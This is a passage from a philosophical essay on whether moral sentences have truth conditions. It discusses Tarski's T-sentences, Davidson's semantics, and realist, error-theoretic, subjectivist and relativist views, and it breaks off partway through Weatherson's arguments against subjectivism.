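The T-sentence for "Sam has a true belief" mentions belief on its right side, but only because the quoted sentence makes two claims, that Sam believes something and that what he believes is so. The second claim is not about Sam's mind. If we confuse the two, we may think that a moral claim cannot be true until somebody believes it.

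"Everything Sam believes about stealing is true" also mentions belief without making truth depend on it. By the schema for beliefs, it amounts to a long list of conditionals: if Sam believes that stealing is wrong, then stealing is wrong; if Sam believes that stealing from the rich is harmless, then it is harmless; and so on. Sam's beliefs determine which claims we have to check, but not whether those claims are true.

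Glanzberg argues that the schema for sentences works because a sentence expresses a particular proposition, and which one it expresses is a contingent fact about the language. If English speakers used "stealing" for what we call helping, the words "Stealing is wrong" would express the proposition that helping is wrong. Their usage would determine what the words meant, but not whether helping is wrong.

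### What asserting a sentence conveys

Another reason why people may hear belief in "Stealing is wrong" is that they normally meet the sentence when somebody asserts it, and people normally assert what they believe. Consider Sam saying:

> Stealing is wrong, but I do not believe it.

This is an example of Moore's paradox, named after G. E. Moore. The remark sounds absurd, yet it describes one of the four cases in the table, where stealing is wrong and Sam does not believe that it is. Ann can describe the same case without absurdity by saying "Stealing is wrong, but Sam does not believe it". Sam can also describe it later, if he comes to think that stealing was wrong all along and that he had failed to see it.

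The truth condition of "Stealing is wrong" does not include the speaker's belief. If the sentence meant "I believe that stealing is wrong" when Sam said it, his remark "Stealing is wrong, but I do not believe it" would be a contradiction, and he could no more suppose it than assert it. But Sam can suppose it, and people suppose something like this whenever they wonder whether they have overlooked a moral fact. So the two halves of the remark do not contradict each other. The problem arises only when Sam asserts them together, because in asserting that stealing is wrong he presents himself as believing it, and he then denies that he does.

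Tarski had to deal with a similar confusion. A critic had charged that his conception of truth committed logic to an uncritical realism, because it made "Snow is white" true if snow is "in fact" white. Tarski replied that he had not used the words "in fact" and asked the critic to drop them. He thought they gave the false impression that the definition lays down when we are entitled to assert a sentence. The definition implies only that anyone who asserts or rejects "Snow is white" must be ready to do the same with the claim that the sentence is true.

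If Ann condemns stealing, she must be ready to call "Stealing is wrong" true, and if Ben thinks that stealing is not wrong, he must be ready to deny that the sentence is true. Neither can learn from the T-sentence for "Stealing is wrong" whether they are entitled to their opinion. Tarski concluded that realists and idealists, empiricists and metaphysicians could all accept his conception of truth without giving up their positions. A moral realist therefore cannot use the T-sentence as evidence that wrongness is independent of what people think, even though its right side does not mention what anyone thinks.

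### What people say when asked

Experiments by the Norwegian philosopher Arne Næss suggest that people easily move between what is true and what they feel sure of. In a study published in 1953, he asked 129 students at the University of Oslo whether certain sentences expressed the same assertion. For the sentence "There is at least one copy of the Bible in the University Library", 87% of those who answered equated it with the version beginning "It is true that", and 84% with the version beginning "It is perfectly certain that". Only 10% equated it with "It is extremely probable that". Certainty concerns a person's state of mind or evidence, so the students seem to have taken "true" to refer partly to their own.

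Asay argues in *Arne Næss's Experiments in Truth* that Næss's respondents did not take "true" and "perfectly certain" to mean the same. When the sentences were negative, as in "There is no copy of the Bible in the University Library", 75% still equated the plain sentence with the version containing "true", but only 7% equated it with the version containing "perfectly certain". If the two phrases meant the same, then "not true" and "not perfectly certain" would too. Before a lottery draw, we may say that it is not perfectly certain that our ticket will lose, but we would be rash to say that it is not true that it will lose.

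According to Asay, the students were judging when they would be prepared to assert each sentence. Næss had encouraged this by telling them to count two sentences as different if they could imagine circumstances in which they would accept one as warranted and reject the other. People who think they should be certain before they assert anything will call a sentence true only when they are certain of it, but the sentence could still be true if they had doubts. None of Næss's examples was a moral sentence, but Asay's explanation does not depend on what the sentences were about.

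Tarski believed that his conception of truth agreed fairly well with everyday usage, but he admitted that he might be mistaken and thought that questionnaires could settle the matter. He had heard that in one group only 15% took "true" to mean "agreeing with reality", while 90% accepted T-sentences such as the one for "It is snowing". He was not surprised, because he thought that many people would not understand the philosophical wording.

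Ulatowski, in *Ordinary Truth in Tarski and Næss*, connects these figures with Næss's interviews in the 1930s. Næss's published percentages were even lower, with 7% accepting "agreement with reality" as a description of truth and 5% accepting "agreement with fact". People also disagreed about a general formula close to the T-schema. One complained that it explained nothing ("It says truth is truth!"), and another said it seemed circular. Ulatowski warns that accepting one T-sentence does not amount to accepting a general theory of truth.

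The 90% did at least accept a truth condition that mentions the weather but not anyone's beliefs about it. This is weak evidence about stealing, because someone may accept such a condition for a sentence about snow but hesitate to accept one for a sentence about right and wrong.

### Sally's marble

The difference between what is true and what someone believes is easiest to see when the believer is someone else. *The Useful Idea of Truth* (2012), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky on the forum LessWrong, explains it with an experiment on young children. A child watches Sally hide a marble in a basket and leave the room. Anne moves the marble to a box, Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks where Sally will look. Children under four typically say the box, where the marble is, while older children say the basket, where Sally believes it is.

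Yudkowsky thinks T-sentences look trivial because both sides use the same English words, and that they stop looking trivial once we consider Sally, who believes the marble is in the basket. Her belief is a pattern in her brain, and the marble is a plastic ball that Anne can move without touching Sally's brain. The belief is true if the marble is in the basket. If Fred believes the same thing, his belief has the same truth condition, and Yudkowsky suggests that we talk about sentences and propositions to discuss what such beliefs have in common.

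The difference is harder to notice when we talk about ourselves. Yudkowsky observes that "I believe the sky is blue, and that's true" usually conveys no more than "The sky is blue". We are usually right about what we believe, and we cannot identify any one of our present beliefs as a mistake. Sam can therefore use "I believe that stealing is wrong" and "Stealing is wrong" almost interchangeably, even though they have different truth conditions. When we talk about someone else, we can separate the two claims. Yudkowsky points out that instead of saying that Jane truly believes that the sky is blue, we could say "Jane believes 'the sky is blue'; also, the sky is blue".

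This may make us suspect that when we call Jane's belief true, we are only comparing it with our own. Yudkowsky replies that our beliefs determine what we predict, but only reality determines what happens. A man convinced that he can fly will still fall if he steps off a cliff. The reply works well for marbles and cliffs, but it is much less clear what would happen to Sam if he were wrong about stealing. Like the T-sentence, the reply therefore does not show that anything outside the believer makes moral beliefs true or false.

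One commenter objected that the essay presented T-sentences as a definition of truth, when Tarski had used them to test definitions. Supporters of many theories of truth say that theirs passes the test, so T-sentences are not exclusive to the view Yudkowsky favours, that truth is correspondence with reality. Yudkowsky accepted that Tarski had not defined truth by these sentences and changed "defined" to "described" in the essay. The objection matters for ethics because someone can accept the T-sentence for "Stealing is wrong" without accepting that there is a moral reality for the claim to match.

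In the essay, Yudkowsky warns against reading too much into the pattern. He invents the word "post-utopian" and imagines a literature professor who teaches students to apply it to certain authors. Even if nobody ever gave the word a meaning, we can fill both gaps of the T-schema with "Elaine is a post-utopian" and get a line that looks like any other T-sentence. Tarski would not have counted it as one, since he required the words of the object language to have clear meanings before anyone defined truth for it. But we cannot tell from the line's form whether "post-utopian" has a meaning, and the same is true of "wrong".

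In a later discussion on the same forum, one participant argued that a belief is worth calling true only if it leads us to expect some experiences and not others. In this participant's view, believing that something is good leads us to expect only that it will meet the conditions for being good, so "moral fact" is an arbitrary label. A defender of moral truth replied that anyone who believes that raising taxes is bad will expect a weaker economy and more unemployment, and may turn out to be mistaken. They then discussed a case in which one person calls increasing welfare "good" and another calls honouring ancestors "good". These two people may agree about everything that will happen and differ only about what to call good. The defender thought that they would mean different things by the word, as if one of them called boulders "trees".

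The example about taxes depends on a link between badness and loss of welfare. We would observe the unemployment, but two people could observe the same unemployment and disagree about whether it was bad. The example therefore persuades only those who already accept the link.

But the objector was asking for a way to find out whether the claim is true, which a T-sentence never provides, even for ordinary claims. In 1969 Tarski imagined a book review that contains the sentence "Not every sentence in this book is true". Its T-sentence states the condition under which it is true, but to find out whether that condition holds we would have to read the book and check its sentences. For "Stealing is wrong", people disagree about how to check. This makes the claim harder to check, but its truth condition still doesn't mention the checking or the beliefs of those who do it.

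Yudkowsky's essay also doesn't support the demand that every true claim must predict something. He considers a photon that has travelled so far into space that it could never affect us. It seems true that the photon still exists, although no experience could confirm it, and he concludes that looking for predictions is a good way to detect empty claims but "not a hard-and-fast rule". A moral claim could likewise predict nothing and still be true. However, the example gives this view only limited help, because we learn what it is for a photon to exist by detecting other photons. Someone who thinks that no moral claim predicts anything would need another explanation of how we know what it is for stealing to be wrong.

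## Truth-conditional semantics for moral sentences

We may know what it is for stealing to be wrong by understanding the sentence "Stealing is wrong". Anyone who understands "Snow is white" knows what has to be so for it to be true, and the same may hold for moral sentences. The American philosopher Donald Davidson developed the theory of meaning that this explanation needs, and in the 1970s several philosophers in Britain used it to defend the idea of moral truth.

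### From truth to meaning

Tarski took translation for granted and used it to test definitions of truth. Davidson (1967), in *Truth and Meaning*, instead treated truth as something we already grasp and used T-sentences to say what sentences mean.

Davidson wanted to explain how people who have learned a finite vocabulary can understand sentences they have never met before. He thought the common answer, that each word stands for a meaning and these meanings combine into the meaning of the sentence, explained nothing. If we ask what "Theaetetus flies" means, we are told only that the meaning of "flies", applied to the meaning of "Theaetetus", yields the meaning of "Theaetetus flies", which we already knew.

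He contrasted this with a problem we can solve, working out whom "the father of the father of Annette" refers to. Two rules are enough. "Annette" refers to Annette, and putting "the father of" before an expression that refers to a person produces one that refers to that person's father. These rules cover infinitely many expressions without mentioning a thing called the meaning of "the father of".

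Davidson wanted rules that pair every sentence s of a language with a sentence p that gives its meaning. We could write the pairs as "s means that p", but "means that" needs explaining as much as meaning itself does. He therefore replaced it with "s is T if and only if p", where "T" is a new predicate and p is either s or a translation of s. If the rules imply a biconditional of this form for every sentence of the language, they satisfy convention T, so "T" applies to exactly the true sentences. Davidson held that knowing what it is for any sentence of a language to be true amounts, in one good sense, to understanding the language.

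On this view, the eight clauses for the small moral language L define a word and also show how somebody who has learned "is wrong", "not" and "some" can understand "Something is not wrong" the first time they hear it.

### "Bardot is good"

Davidson held that evaluative sentences such as "Bardot is good", about the film star Brigitte Bardot, raise no special problem for a truth definition. Even people who think that such sentences have no truth value should not, he wrote, "boggle at" the line "'Bardot is good' is true if and only if Bardot is good". The theory has to relate the sentence to others that contain its words, such as "Bardot is good and Bardot is foolish", but it does not have to explain goodness. Anything mysterious about "good" on the left side of the line therefore remains mysterious on the right.

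"Bardot is a good actress" is harder, because a good actress need not be both good and an actress. We could treat "is a good actress" as a single word with its own clause, but then we would need other clauses for "is a good mother", "is a good companion to dogs", and so on without end. The problem is grammatical rather than ethical. Smart (1984) points out in *Ethics, Persuasion and Truth* that "big" behaves the same way, since a big mouse is a small mammal.

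There is a strong argument that moral sentences have truth conditions like any others. People understand new moral sentences as easily as new sentences about the weather, and they combine the two ("It is raining and you ought to lend her your coat"). Truth conditions explain how we understand the first half of that sentence. If the second half worked differently, we would need a second theory of meaning for moral words and a third for mixtures. That would make our account of meaning much more complicated, and the grammar of moral sentences gives us no reason to accept the complication. Opponents can still try to develop these extra theories, and whether they succeed depends largely on how well they explain moral sentences that occur inside longer ones.

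The theory can also mention speakers when a sentence requires it. Davidson's clause for "I am tired" implies that the sentence is true, as spoken by a person at a time, if and only if that person is tired at that time. A subjectivist could similarly say that "Courage is good" is true, as spoken by Smith, if and only if Smith approves of courage. Smart rejects this proposal because a person may approve of making true each of two complicated sentences without noticing that they are incompatible, and both of the corresponding moral claims would then be true on the subjectivist's account. Smart concludes that the truth condition should not mention the speaker, and that we should explain the impression that the speaker has an attitude by what people normally convey in making such remarks.

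### Plain T-sentences and moral realism

Mark Platts, in the last chapter of *Ways of Meaning* (1979), used Davidson's theory to defend moral realism. Critics of realism had often assumed that moral sentences could state facts only if we could restate those facts in other terms, for example as facts about happiness or social approval. Platts replied that a theory of meaning need not provide such a restatement. He called a truth theory "austere" if its clause for a word like "courageous" reuses the word on the right side without analyzing it. If we accept such a clause for "white", we have no reason to demand more for "courageous".

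Platts added that a person can understand "courageous" well enough to use it and still have much to learn about which acts are courageous. He held that we can improve our moral beliefs by attending carefully to people and situations, without changing what our moral words mean. On this view, the truth condition of "That was courageous" can hold even if nobody present recognises that it does.

In *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981), John McDowell challenged a different attempt at restatement, based on the view of many philosophers that a word such as "courageous" combines a neutral description with an attitude of approval. If that view were correct, someone who did not understand the point of admiring courage could still learn from the description alone which acts to call courageous. McDowell doubted that this is generally possible. The acts may have nothing in common that an outsider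 could recognise, and perhaps only people who understand why anyone would admire them can see what unites them. If McDowell is right, the moral word has to appear on the right side because no neutral phrase could replace it.

In an essay based on a 1983 Oxford talk, David Wiggins drew on work by Davidson and McDowell to ask what truth must be like if a Tarski-style theory is to make sense of what speakers say and do. He listed several "marks" of truth and considered whether moral judgments could have them. One mark is that a belief's truth cannot consist simply in somebody's believing it. Another is that, in favourable conditions, people will come to agree on what is true because it is true. Rumfitt (2022), in *Truth, Marks of Truth, and Conditionals*, agrees with Wiggins that we should explain truth through its connections with other notions instead of defining it, but doubts that such convergence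 is a mark of truth.

Platts and Wiggins also thought that a good deal depends on whether realism is true. According to Sayre-McCord's *The Many Moral Realisms*, Wiggins argued that our lives will not seem meaningful to us unless we think our goals have value besides our having chosen them. Platts feared that without such beliefs our desires would fade. These concerns may be a reason to hope that realism is true, but they are not evidence for it.

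Platts was a more straightforward realist than Wiggins and McDowell, who both thought that values have some essential connection with human responses. All three could use the same plain T-sentences, which suggests that the sentences remove an obstacle to realism without establishing it.

### Snow and grass

The most familiar objection to Davidson is that "'Snow is white' is true if and only if grass is green" is correct but does not give the meaning of "Snow is white". Tarski excluded such sentences by requiring the right-hand side to translate the quoted sentence, but Davidson cannot require this without assuming the knowledge of meaning that he wants to explain.

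Davidson replied that we should judge the whole theory, not a single line. The line "'Snow is white' is true if and only if grass is green" would have to follow from clauses for "snow" and "white" that also give correct results for every other sentence containing those words. Suppose "snow" stands for grass and green things satisfy "is white". Then "That is white", said by someone pointing at a sheet of paper, would be true if and only if the paper was green. Davidson thought sentences with words like "that" provide a very sensitive test, because their truth changes with the speaker and the occasion.

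The test is less effective against the rewritten clause for L, on which a kind of action satisfies "is wrong" if and only if most people condemn it. If people happen to condemn all and only the wrong kinds, every line that follows from the clause is correct, and no act can serve as a counterexample. In 1967 Davidson held that a theory that always matched truths with truths would leave out nothing essential to meaning. He later saw that he needed more, and when he reprinted the article in 1984, he added a note explaining that T-sentences are empirical generalisations about speakers, so they must hold as laws and not by coincidence. They must also support claims about what would be the case if things were different.

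This lets an interpreter test the clause about condemnation by asking English speakers whether cruelty would still be wrong if most people came to approve of it. If they say yes, the clause does not fit their use of "wrong", even if it gives the right results at present. The speakers might be mistaken about morality, but the question is what they mean. Davidson thus replaces translation with a theory of the whole language that fits the speakers' actual and possible uses of it.

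Some rivals pass even this stricter test. Suppose utilitarianism is necessarily true. Then "wrong" and "fails to produce the most happiness" apply to the same acts in all possible circumstances. Yet a person can fully understand "Stealing is wrong" and reject utilitarianism.

### Someone who lacks the concept

Neither the clause for "is wrong" in L nor the T-sentence for "Stealing is wrong" will give anyone the concept of wrongness. Michael Dummett criticised Davidson's programme on this point. He thought a theory of meaning should explain what it is to have the concepts that a language expresses, and he called a theory that does this "full-blooded" and one that presupposes the concepts "modest".

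Davidson wrote that his theory does not help answer what individual words mean, and he accepted this limitation. McDowell went further and argued that a theory of meaning should be modest, meaning that it should not try to explain our concepts to someone who shares none of them. He doubted that such an explanation is possible, and his view of "courageous" shows why he would expect it to fail for moral words in particular.

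A T-sentence can still be informative for people who have the concept but don't know the language. An English speaker who knows no French learns something from "'Voler est mal' is true if and only if stealing is wrong". The limitation is not specific to moral words, since someone blind from birth will not learn the concept of whiteness from a T-sentence.

The objection therefore doesn't show that the truth condition is wrong or incomplete, but it limits what a moral realist can conclude from that condition. An expressivist may say that nobody has the concept "wrong" without a readiness to disapprove, and a realist may say that having it requires only an ability to recognise a certain property. Both can accept the same T-sentence, because it presupposes the concept they disagree about.

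### Silk's puzzle

A different way of stating truth conditions raises a problem for moral sentences in particular. Many philosophers and linguists identify a sentence's truth condition with the set of possible worlds, or complete ways things might have been, in which it is true. Understanding a sentence then includes being able to tell which possibilities make it true. People who understand "The diamond is inside the box" can look at pictures of different situations and rule out those in which the diamond is somewhere else.

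Silk (2013), in *Truth Conditions and the Meanings of Ethical Terms*, asks how possible-worlds truth conditions apply to "Torturing babies for fun is wrong". If the sentence is true, it seems it could not have been false, so it is true in every possible world. So are mathematical truths, such as the theorem that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. The two sentences therefore have the same truth condition despite their different subjects. Understanding the moral sentence would also take no skill, since there would be no worlds to rule out.

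We could avoid the puzzle by denying that moral sentences are true or false, or by saying that torturing babies for fun might not have been wrong. Silk sees drawbacks in both replies. We could also say that the two sentences express different propositions even though they are true in the same worlds. Silk sets this reply aside to see whether truth conditions could distinguish the sentences, and proposes that moral sentences distinguish among moral standards as factual sentences distinguish among worlds. To understand "Grass is green", we need to be able to rule out worlds in which grass isn't green, and to understand the sentence about torture, we need to be able to rule out moral standards on which torturing babies for fun isn't wrong, whether or not any such standard is correct.

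Silk denies that this is relativism. The semantics specifies what the correct moral standard would have to be like for a sentence to be true, but leaves open which standard is correct and whether that depends on anyone's attitudes. Silk also distinguishes three questions that philosophers often confuse: what a moral sentence means, which property all wrong acts share, and what makes wrong acts wrong. A utilitarian answer to the second question should not be part of the answer to the first, because a fully informed opponent of utilitarianism could reject it and still understand the sentence.

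Davidson's own theory, which Silk does not discuss, does not treat truth conditions as sets of worlds. Its T-sentence for the torture sentence mentions torture, and its T-sentence for the theorem mentions maps. No clauses for "torturing", "colour" and "is wrong" that worked throughout English would swap the two sentences' truth conditions. This deals with the example about maps but not with the utilitarian's clause, which would give correct results for every sentence of L in every possible world.

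An interpreter can use sentences about belief to choose between the two clauses. If "wrong" meant "fails to produce the most happiness", then "Sam believes that stealing is wrong" would be true only if Sam believed that stealing fails to produce the most happiness. But Sam may believe that stealing is wrong and have no opinion about happiness. The interpreter can thus use facts about what people believe to reject the utilitarian's clause and keep the plain one, which does not mention belief. In 1967, however, Davidson listed belief sentences among those for which nobody yet had a satisfactory theory.

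### T-sentences without moral facts

An error theorist can accept all of this. Suppose that nothing is wrong, so that no kind of action satisfies "x is wrong" in L. By the eight clauses, "Stealing is wrong" and "Something is wrong" are both false. Their T-sentences still hold, because both sides of each are false. Believers and atheists can likewise both accept that "God loves you" is true if and only if God loves you.

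John Mackie defended error theory with this distinction between meaning and reality. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, he insisted that an account of what moral words mean cannot take the place of an account of what there is. R. M. Hare had imagined two worlds, one with objective values and one without, in which people go on caring about the same things, and had concluded that the worlds did not really differ. Mackie replied in *Ethics* (1977) that something "backs up and validates" some of people's concerns in one world but not in the other. People in both worlds could speak the same language and accept the same T-sentences.

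Selim Berker disputes this standard reading of Mackie in *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist*, but the point about T-sentences doesn't depend on who held the view or on accepting error theory. Smart thought that "ought" and "good" fit Tarski's pattern even though ethics is about what to do, not what the world is like. He concluded that "technical semantics" cannot decide whether ethics is factual, and that we have to look at how moral language functions in people's lives.

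There are limits to how neutral a semantics can be. Tiefensee's *'Ought' and Error* shows that error theory conflicts with the theory of "ought" that most linguists use. On that theory, the relevant possible situations are ranked by a moral standard. "The poor ought to be helped" is true if and only if the poor are helped in all the best situations, and "It is permissible to help the poor" is true if and only if they are helped in at least one of them. An error theorist believes that there is no moral standard to rank by. Perhaps, then, no situation is best, and every "ought" sentence is true because there are no best situations in which it could fail. Or perhaps all situations are equally good, and everything that happens in any of them is permissible. Either way, some moral sentences are true, which error theorists deny.

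Bart Streumer and Daniel Wodak have replied that the semantics is at fault. It assumes that an act is permissible unless we ought not to do it, and they argue that this is a moral claim that does not belong in a theory of meaning. They compare the error theorist to someone who thinks that nothing is spiritually pure or impure, a view that may well be right whatever the semantics of "pure" implies. Tiefensee and Wheeler, in *Why formal objections to the error theory are sound*, answer that a view can seem consistent when it is not, and that error theorists still have to explain how "obligatory" and "permissible" differ in meaning if no sentence that ascribes either is true.

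Plain clauses avoid the conflict, but only by leaving the difference between "permissible" and "obligatory" unexplained. On these clauses, an act satisfies "is permissible" if and only if it is permissible, and "is obligatory" if and only if it is obligatory, which allows that neither word applies to any act. Because the clauses rely on our already understanding both words, they are neutral between realists and error theorists but cannot teach anyone a moral concept.

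Error theorists who want people to go on making moral claims face a further question. Wright (1995), in *Truth in Ethics*, observes that ordinary moral criticism distinguishes acceptable claims from unacceptable ones. If this is a good distinction among claims that are all supposedly false, he asks, why insist on an account of moral truth that makes them false? An error theorist can decline to tie moral truth to acceptability, since the T-sentences do not mention it.

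### Holding true

If we are describing our own language, we can test a truth theory by seeing whether each T-sentence is right. Davidson was more interested in an interpreter who knows nothing of the speakers' language, and he adopted the term "radical translation" for this case from the American philosopher W. V. Quine. The interpreter's problem is circular, because finding out what people mean by their words requires knowing what they believe, and vice versa.

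Davidson thought that we can break into this circle because we can sometimes tell that people hold a sentence true before we understand it. The interpreter collects sentences that speakers hold true, notes when they do so, and looks for a truth theory that matches them, as far as possible, with sentences that the interpreter also holds true. This policy is called the principle of charity. An interpreter who attributed mostly absurd beliefs to people would have no reason to think that the interpretation was correct. The principle doesn't require perfect agreement, however. Where the match fails, somebody is mistaken, and Davidson allows that it may be the interpreter.

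Some speakers might hold "X is kesh" true when "X" stands for theft, cruelty, betrayal or eating pork. An interpreter who eats pork may translate "kesh" as "wrong" and conclude that either the speakers or the interpreter is mistaken about pork. If the interpreter instead translates it as "forbidden by the priests", everything the speakers hold true may be true. The second translation produces more agreement between interpreter and speakers. But if the speakers also hold true a sentence that seems to mean "The priests once permitted something kesh", the first fits better. Davidson admitted that such constraints will not single out one theory.

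The T-sentence for "Theft is kesh" will not mention the beliefs that served as evidence for it, whichever translation the interpreter chooses. Similarly, a detective's conclusion about who was in the house does not mention the witnesses' beliefs that support it.

### Charity about values

In later essays, including *Expressing Evaluations* (1984), Davidson extended the method to evaluative sentences. The interpreter's evidence now includes which sentences people want to be true as well as which they hold true. Someone who holds "It would be good if the war ended" true will usually want "The war has ended" to be true. If the interpreter finds that a word links acceptance and desire in this way, they have a reason to translate it as "good". This evidence also helps with "kesh", because we would expect people who think theft is wrong to want it to stop.

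Davidson concluded that the principle of charity applies to values too. He argued that we can understand other people's wants only if many of them resemble our own, and that a moral disagreement makes sense only against a background of shared judgments. This supports the view that people who disagree about eating pork are disagreeing about the same question. It does not show that their shared judgments are true, since two people may share a mistake.

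Davidson argued that most of anyone's beliefs must be true, because what a belief is about depends on what normally causes it. Register (2006), in *Donald Davidson and Moral Realism*, applies this argument to ethics, claiming that moral beliefs have truth conditions in the world as their contents, so the considerations that defeat general scepticism should also defeat moral scepticism. The weak step is from "most beliefs" to "most moral beliefs". People who believed in witches were right about many ordinary things, such as houses, cattle and rain, but wrong about who had cast which spell. An error theorist can accept Davidson's conclusion about beliefs in general and count moral beliefs among the exceptions.

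For an interpreter, beliefs are evidence of meaning. Dogramaci's *Are We Playing a Moral Lottery?* (2021) considers theories on which beliefs also help to determine meaning. One of these, which he calls Truth-Max, implies that, within certain constraints, the correct assignment of contents to a person's beliefs is the one that makes as many of them true as possible.

Dogramaci responds to an argument by Sharon Street, who holds that if evolution had taken another path, humans might have thought infanticide praiseworthy. Street argues that people would have false moral beliefs on nearly all of the many such paths, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if ours were true. Dogramaci replies that this assumes our counterparts would have the same moral concepts as we do. If Truth-Max is right, their very different judgments may give them different concepts. When they say something that sounds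 like "Infanticide is not wrong", their word "wrong" may express a different concept from ours, so their claim and our claim that infanticide is wrong may both be true.

Street and Gilbert Harman conclude from charity of this kind that moral claims are true only relative to somebody's attitudes or moral framework. Dogramaci argues that charity fits better with moral truths that do not depend on anyone's mind. If two groups have different concepts, both can be right without anything being true "for us" and false "for them". Our beliefs help determine which concept our word "wrong" expresses, but not which acts fall under that concept. If we had believed other things, the sentence "Infanticide is wrong" might have meant something else, but infanticide would still have been wrong.

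This keeps belief out of the truth condition, but it implies that the two groups are talking past each other. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons object that the groups plainly do disagree, so the theory must be mistaken. Dogramaci does not share their intuition and finds it unclear what people so unlike us would be thinking. He counts the result as an advantage because it removes the threat of coincidence by making it easy for each group to be right about what its own word applies to. The two groups could accept each other's T-sentences, agree on the truth of every sentence in both languages, and still fight over whether to protect infants.

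## Accounts that define moral truth by attitudes or warranted belief

Dogramaci allowed that a group's beliefs help to determine what its word "wrong" means, but he kept those beliefs out of the truth condition of "Infanticide is wrong". Subjectivists and many relativists think that the truth condition itself includes a state of mind once we spell out what "wrong" means. Wright made the related proposal that moral truth is a kind of warrant that a claim would keep however much further we looked into it.

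### Speaker subjectivism

On the simplest version of subjectivism, "Stealing is wrong" is true if and only if the speaker disapproves of stealing. The view is attractive partly because it requires only psychological facts, and everyone agrees that people disapprove of things. It also explains why someone who sincerely calls stealing wrong usually has some inclination against it. Finally, it allows moral sentences to be true or false, whereas Ayer had to deny that they are either.

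In *The Subjectivist Consequences of Expressivism*, Suikkanen separates two claims called subjectivism. The first, about meaning, is that moral sentences report the speaker's attitudes. The second, about right and wrong, is that an act is wrong if and only if I disapprove of it. The first implies the second, because if my sentence "Stealing is wrong" reports only that I disapprove of stealing, then stealing is wrong whenever I disapprove of it. The second does not imply the first. Someone might think that wrongness is a property distinct from disapproval and that acts acquire it when I disapprove of them. On this strange moral theory, we still could not translate "Stealing is wrong" as "I disapprove of stealing".

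### Why "wrong" cannot mean "believed to be wrong"

Suppose we use belief instead of disapproval and say that "x is wrong" means "I believe that x is wrong". The definition contains the word it defines, so we can apply it again to its own result:

1. Stealing is wrong.
2. I believe that stealing is wrong.
3. I believe that I believe that stealing is wrong.
4. I believe that I believe that I believe that stealing is wrong.

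Every line in the series is supposed to mean the same as the first, and every line still contains "wrong", so however far we go, we never find out what the person believes about stealing. If we define "right" in the same way, the two series differ only in their last word, which is the word we wanted to explain. The same problem arises if we change "I believe" to "most people believe".

Defining "wrong" as "called 'wrong'" would stop the regress, because the definition mentions the word without using it. But "Stealing is wrong" would then be a claim about an English word, and the French sentence "Voler est mal", which is not about English, could not translate it.

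Defining moral truth by disapproval avoids the regress, because "I disapprove of stealing" contains no moral word and the unfolding ends after one step. This works only if we can explain disapproval without mentioning moral belief. If disapproving of stealing consists in believing that it is wrong, the regress starts again. A subjectivist therefore has to treat disapproval as something like a feeling or a readiness to blame, and has to distinguish moral disapproval from the kind we feel towards bad table manners without using the word "wrong".

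The regress affects only definitions. Someone who already understands "wrong" can consistently hold that stealing is wrong if and only if most people believe it is. This thesis is not empty, but it wrongly makes the majority infallible.

### "I am hungry"

Convention T seems to count against any mention of attitudes, but Tarski designed it for languages in which a sentence has the same truth value whoever utters it. English is not like that. Suppose that Ann says "I am hungry" and Ben, who has just eaten, applies the T-schema to her words:

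> "I am hungry" is true if and only if I am hungry.

When Ben uses this line, its right side is about Ben. Since he is not hungry, he would have to conclude that Ann has said something false. Removing the quotation marks gives the right result only when the speaker does it, at the time of speaking. Davidson's clause for "I am tired" avoids this problem by mentioning the speaker and the time.

A subjectivist who treats "Gambling is wrong" in the same way can also accept the plain T-sentence, "'Gambling is wrong' is true if and only if gambling is wrong", for her own present words. She will add that the right side, when she uses it, means that she disapproves of gambling. A realist accepts the T-sentence but denies that the right side means this, so they disagree about how to translate the right side.

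Simple subjectivism also conflicts with how people interpret each other's moral claims. If Ann says "Gambling is wrong", Ben will infer that what she said is true if and only if gambling is wrong. He would never infer that her statement "I am hungry" is true if and only if he is hungry, because "I" refers to Ann. If simple subjectivism were correct, his inference about gambling would be the same mistake.

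### Groups, contexts and assessors

A group relativist replaces the speaker's attitude with the standards of the speaker's group. "Gambling is wrong" is true if and only if those standards forbid gambling. Individuals can now be mistaken, because they may misjudge what their group's standards require. Members of one group can also contradict each other.

Contextualism is a more general view. According to Pravato's *The Meaning and Use of Normative Language* (2016), contextualists hold that a moral sentence can express different propositions in different contexts, for instance when different people use it. "I'm American" can be true when one person says it and false when another does. Similarly, "Eating fish is wrong" might mean that eating fish is wrong by the speaker's standards.

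Context can affect what a sentence means without making its truth depend on anyone's opinion. Bush and Moss (2020), in *Misunderstanding Metaethics*, give the example of "The hospital is not far", whose meaning may depend on whether we are walking or driving, although the distance is objective. They also note that a gesture may be wrong in a culture where it is insulting and acceptable in another. Someone who thinks needless insults are wrong everywhere can accept this. A contextualist puts attitudes into the truth condition only by adding that the relevant moral standards are those some person or group accepts.

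Pravato's argument against a single correct standard begins with a difference between moral and descriptive words. We doubt that somebody who calls grass and emeralds red knows what "red" means, but we may think that somebody who calls charity wrong and cruelty acceptable understands "wrong" and has appalling views. The conventions governing "wrong" thus seem to permit many different standards, and Pravato thinks the best explanation is that no single standard is correct. The evidence about words is persuasive, but it does not by itself establish the conclusion about morality because, as Silk argued, the meaning of a moral sentence may leave open which standard is correct even if one of them is.

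In a narrower sense of "relativist", which Pravato also uses, relativists think that "Eating fish is wrong" expresses the same proposition whoever says it, but that the proposition may be true for one person assessing it and false for another. *Beyond minimalism*, a study of what moral realism requires, makes clear that such relativists can accept that moral claims are capable of truth and that some of them are true. They can also keep the plain T-sentence for other people's words. If Ann says "Gambling is wrong", Ben applies his own standards both to the claim that her sentence is true and to the claim that gambling is wrong, so he will accept both or neither. But these relativists also need a second notion, "true for Ann", which the T-schema does not explain.

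### Reporting what others say

Brian Weatherson's blog post *Moral Subjectivism* (2003) offers three linguistic arguments against the view that "wrong" works like "I". The arguments still work if the disputed practice is gambling.

1. Ben says "Gambling is wrong", and Ann reports, "Ben said that gambling is wrong." Her report is accurate. In reports of this kind, however, "I" refers to the person reporting: if Ann says "Ben said that I am an idiot", the idiot is Ann. If "wrong" worked in the same way, Ann would be reporting that Ben said that Ann disapproves of gambling, and he did not say that.
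2. Ann, who has nothing against gambling, says: "When Ben said 'Gambling is wrong' he spoke truly, even though gambling is not wrong." On the subjectivist's account both halves may be true, but English speakers hear a contradiction. Weatherson credits this argument to Ernest Lepore and Herman Cappelen.
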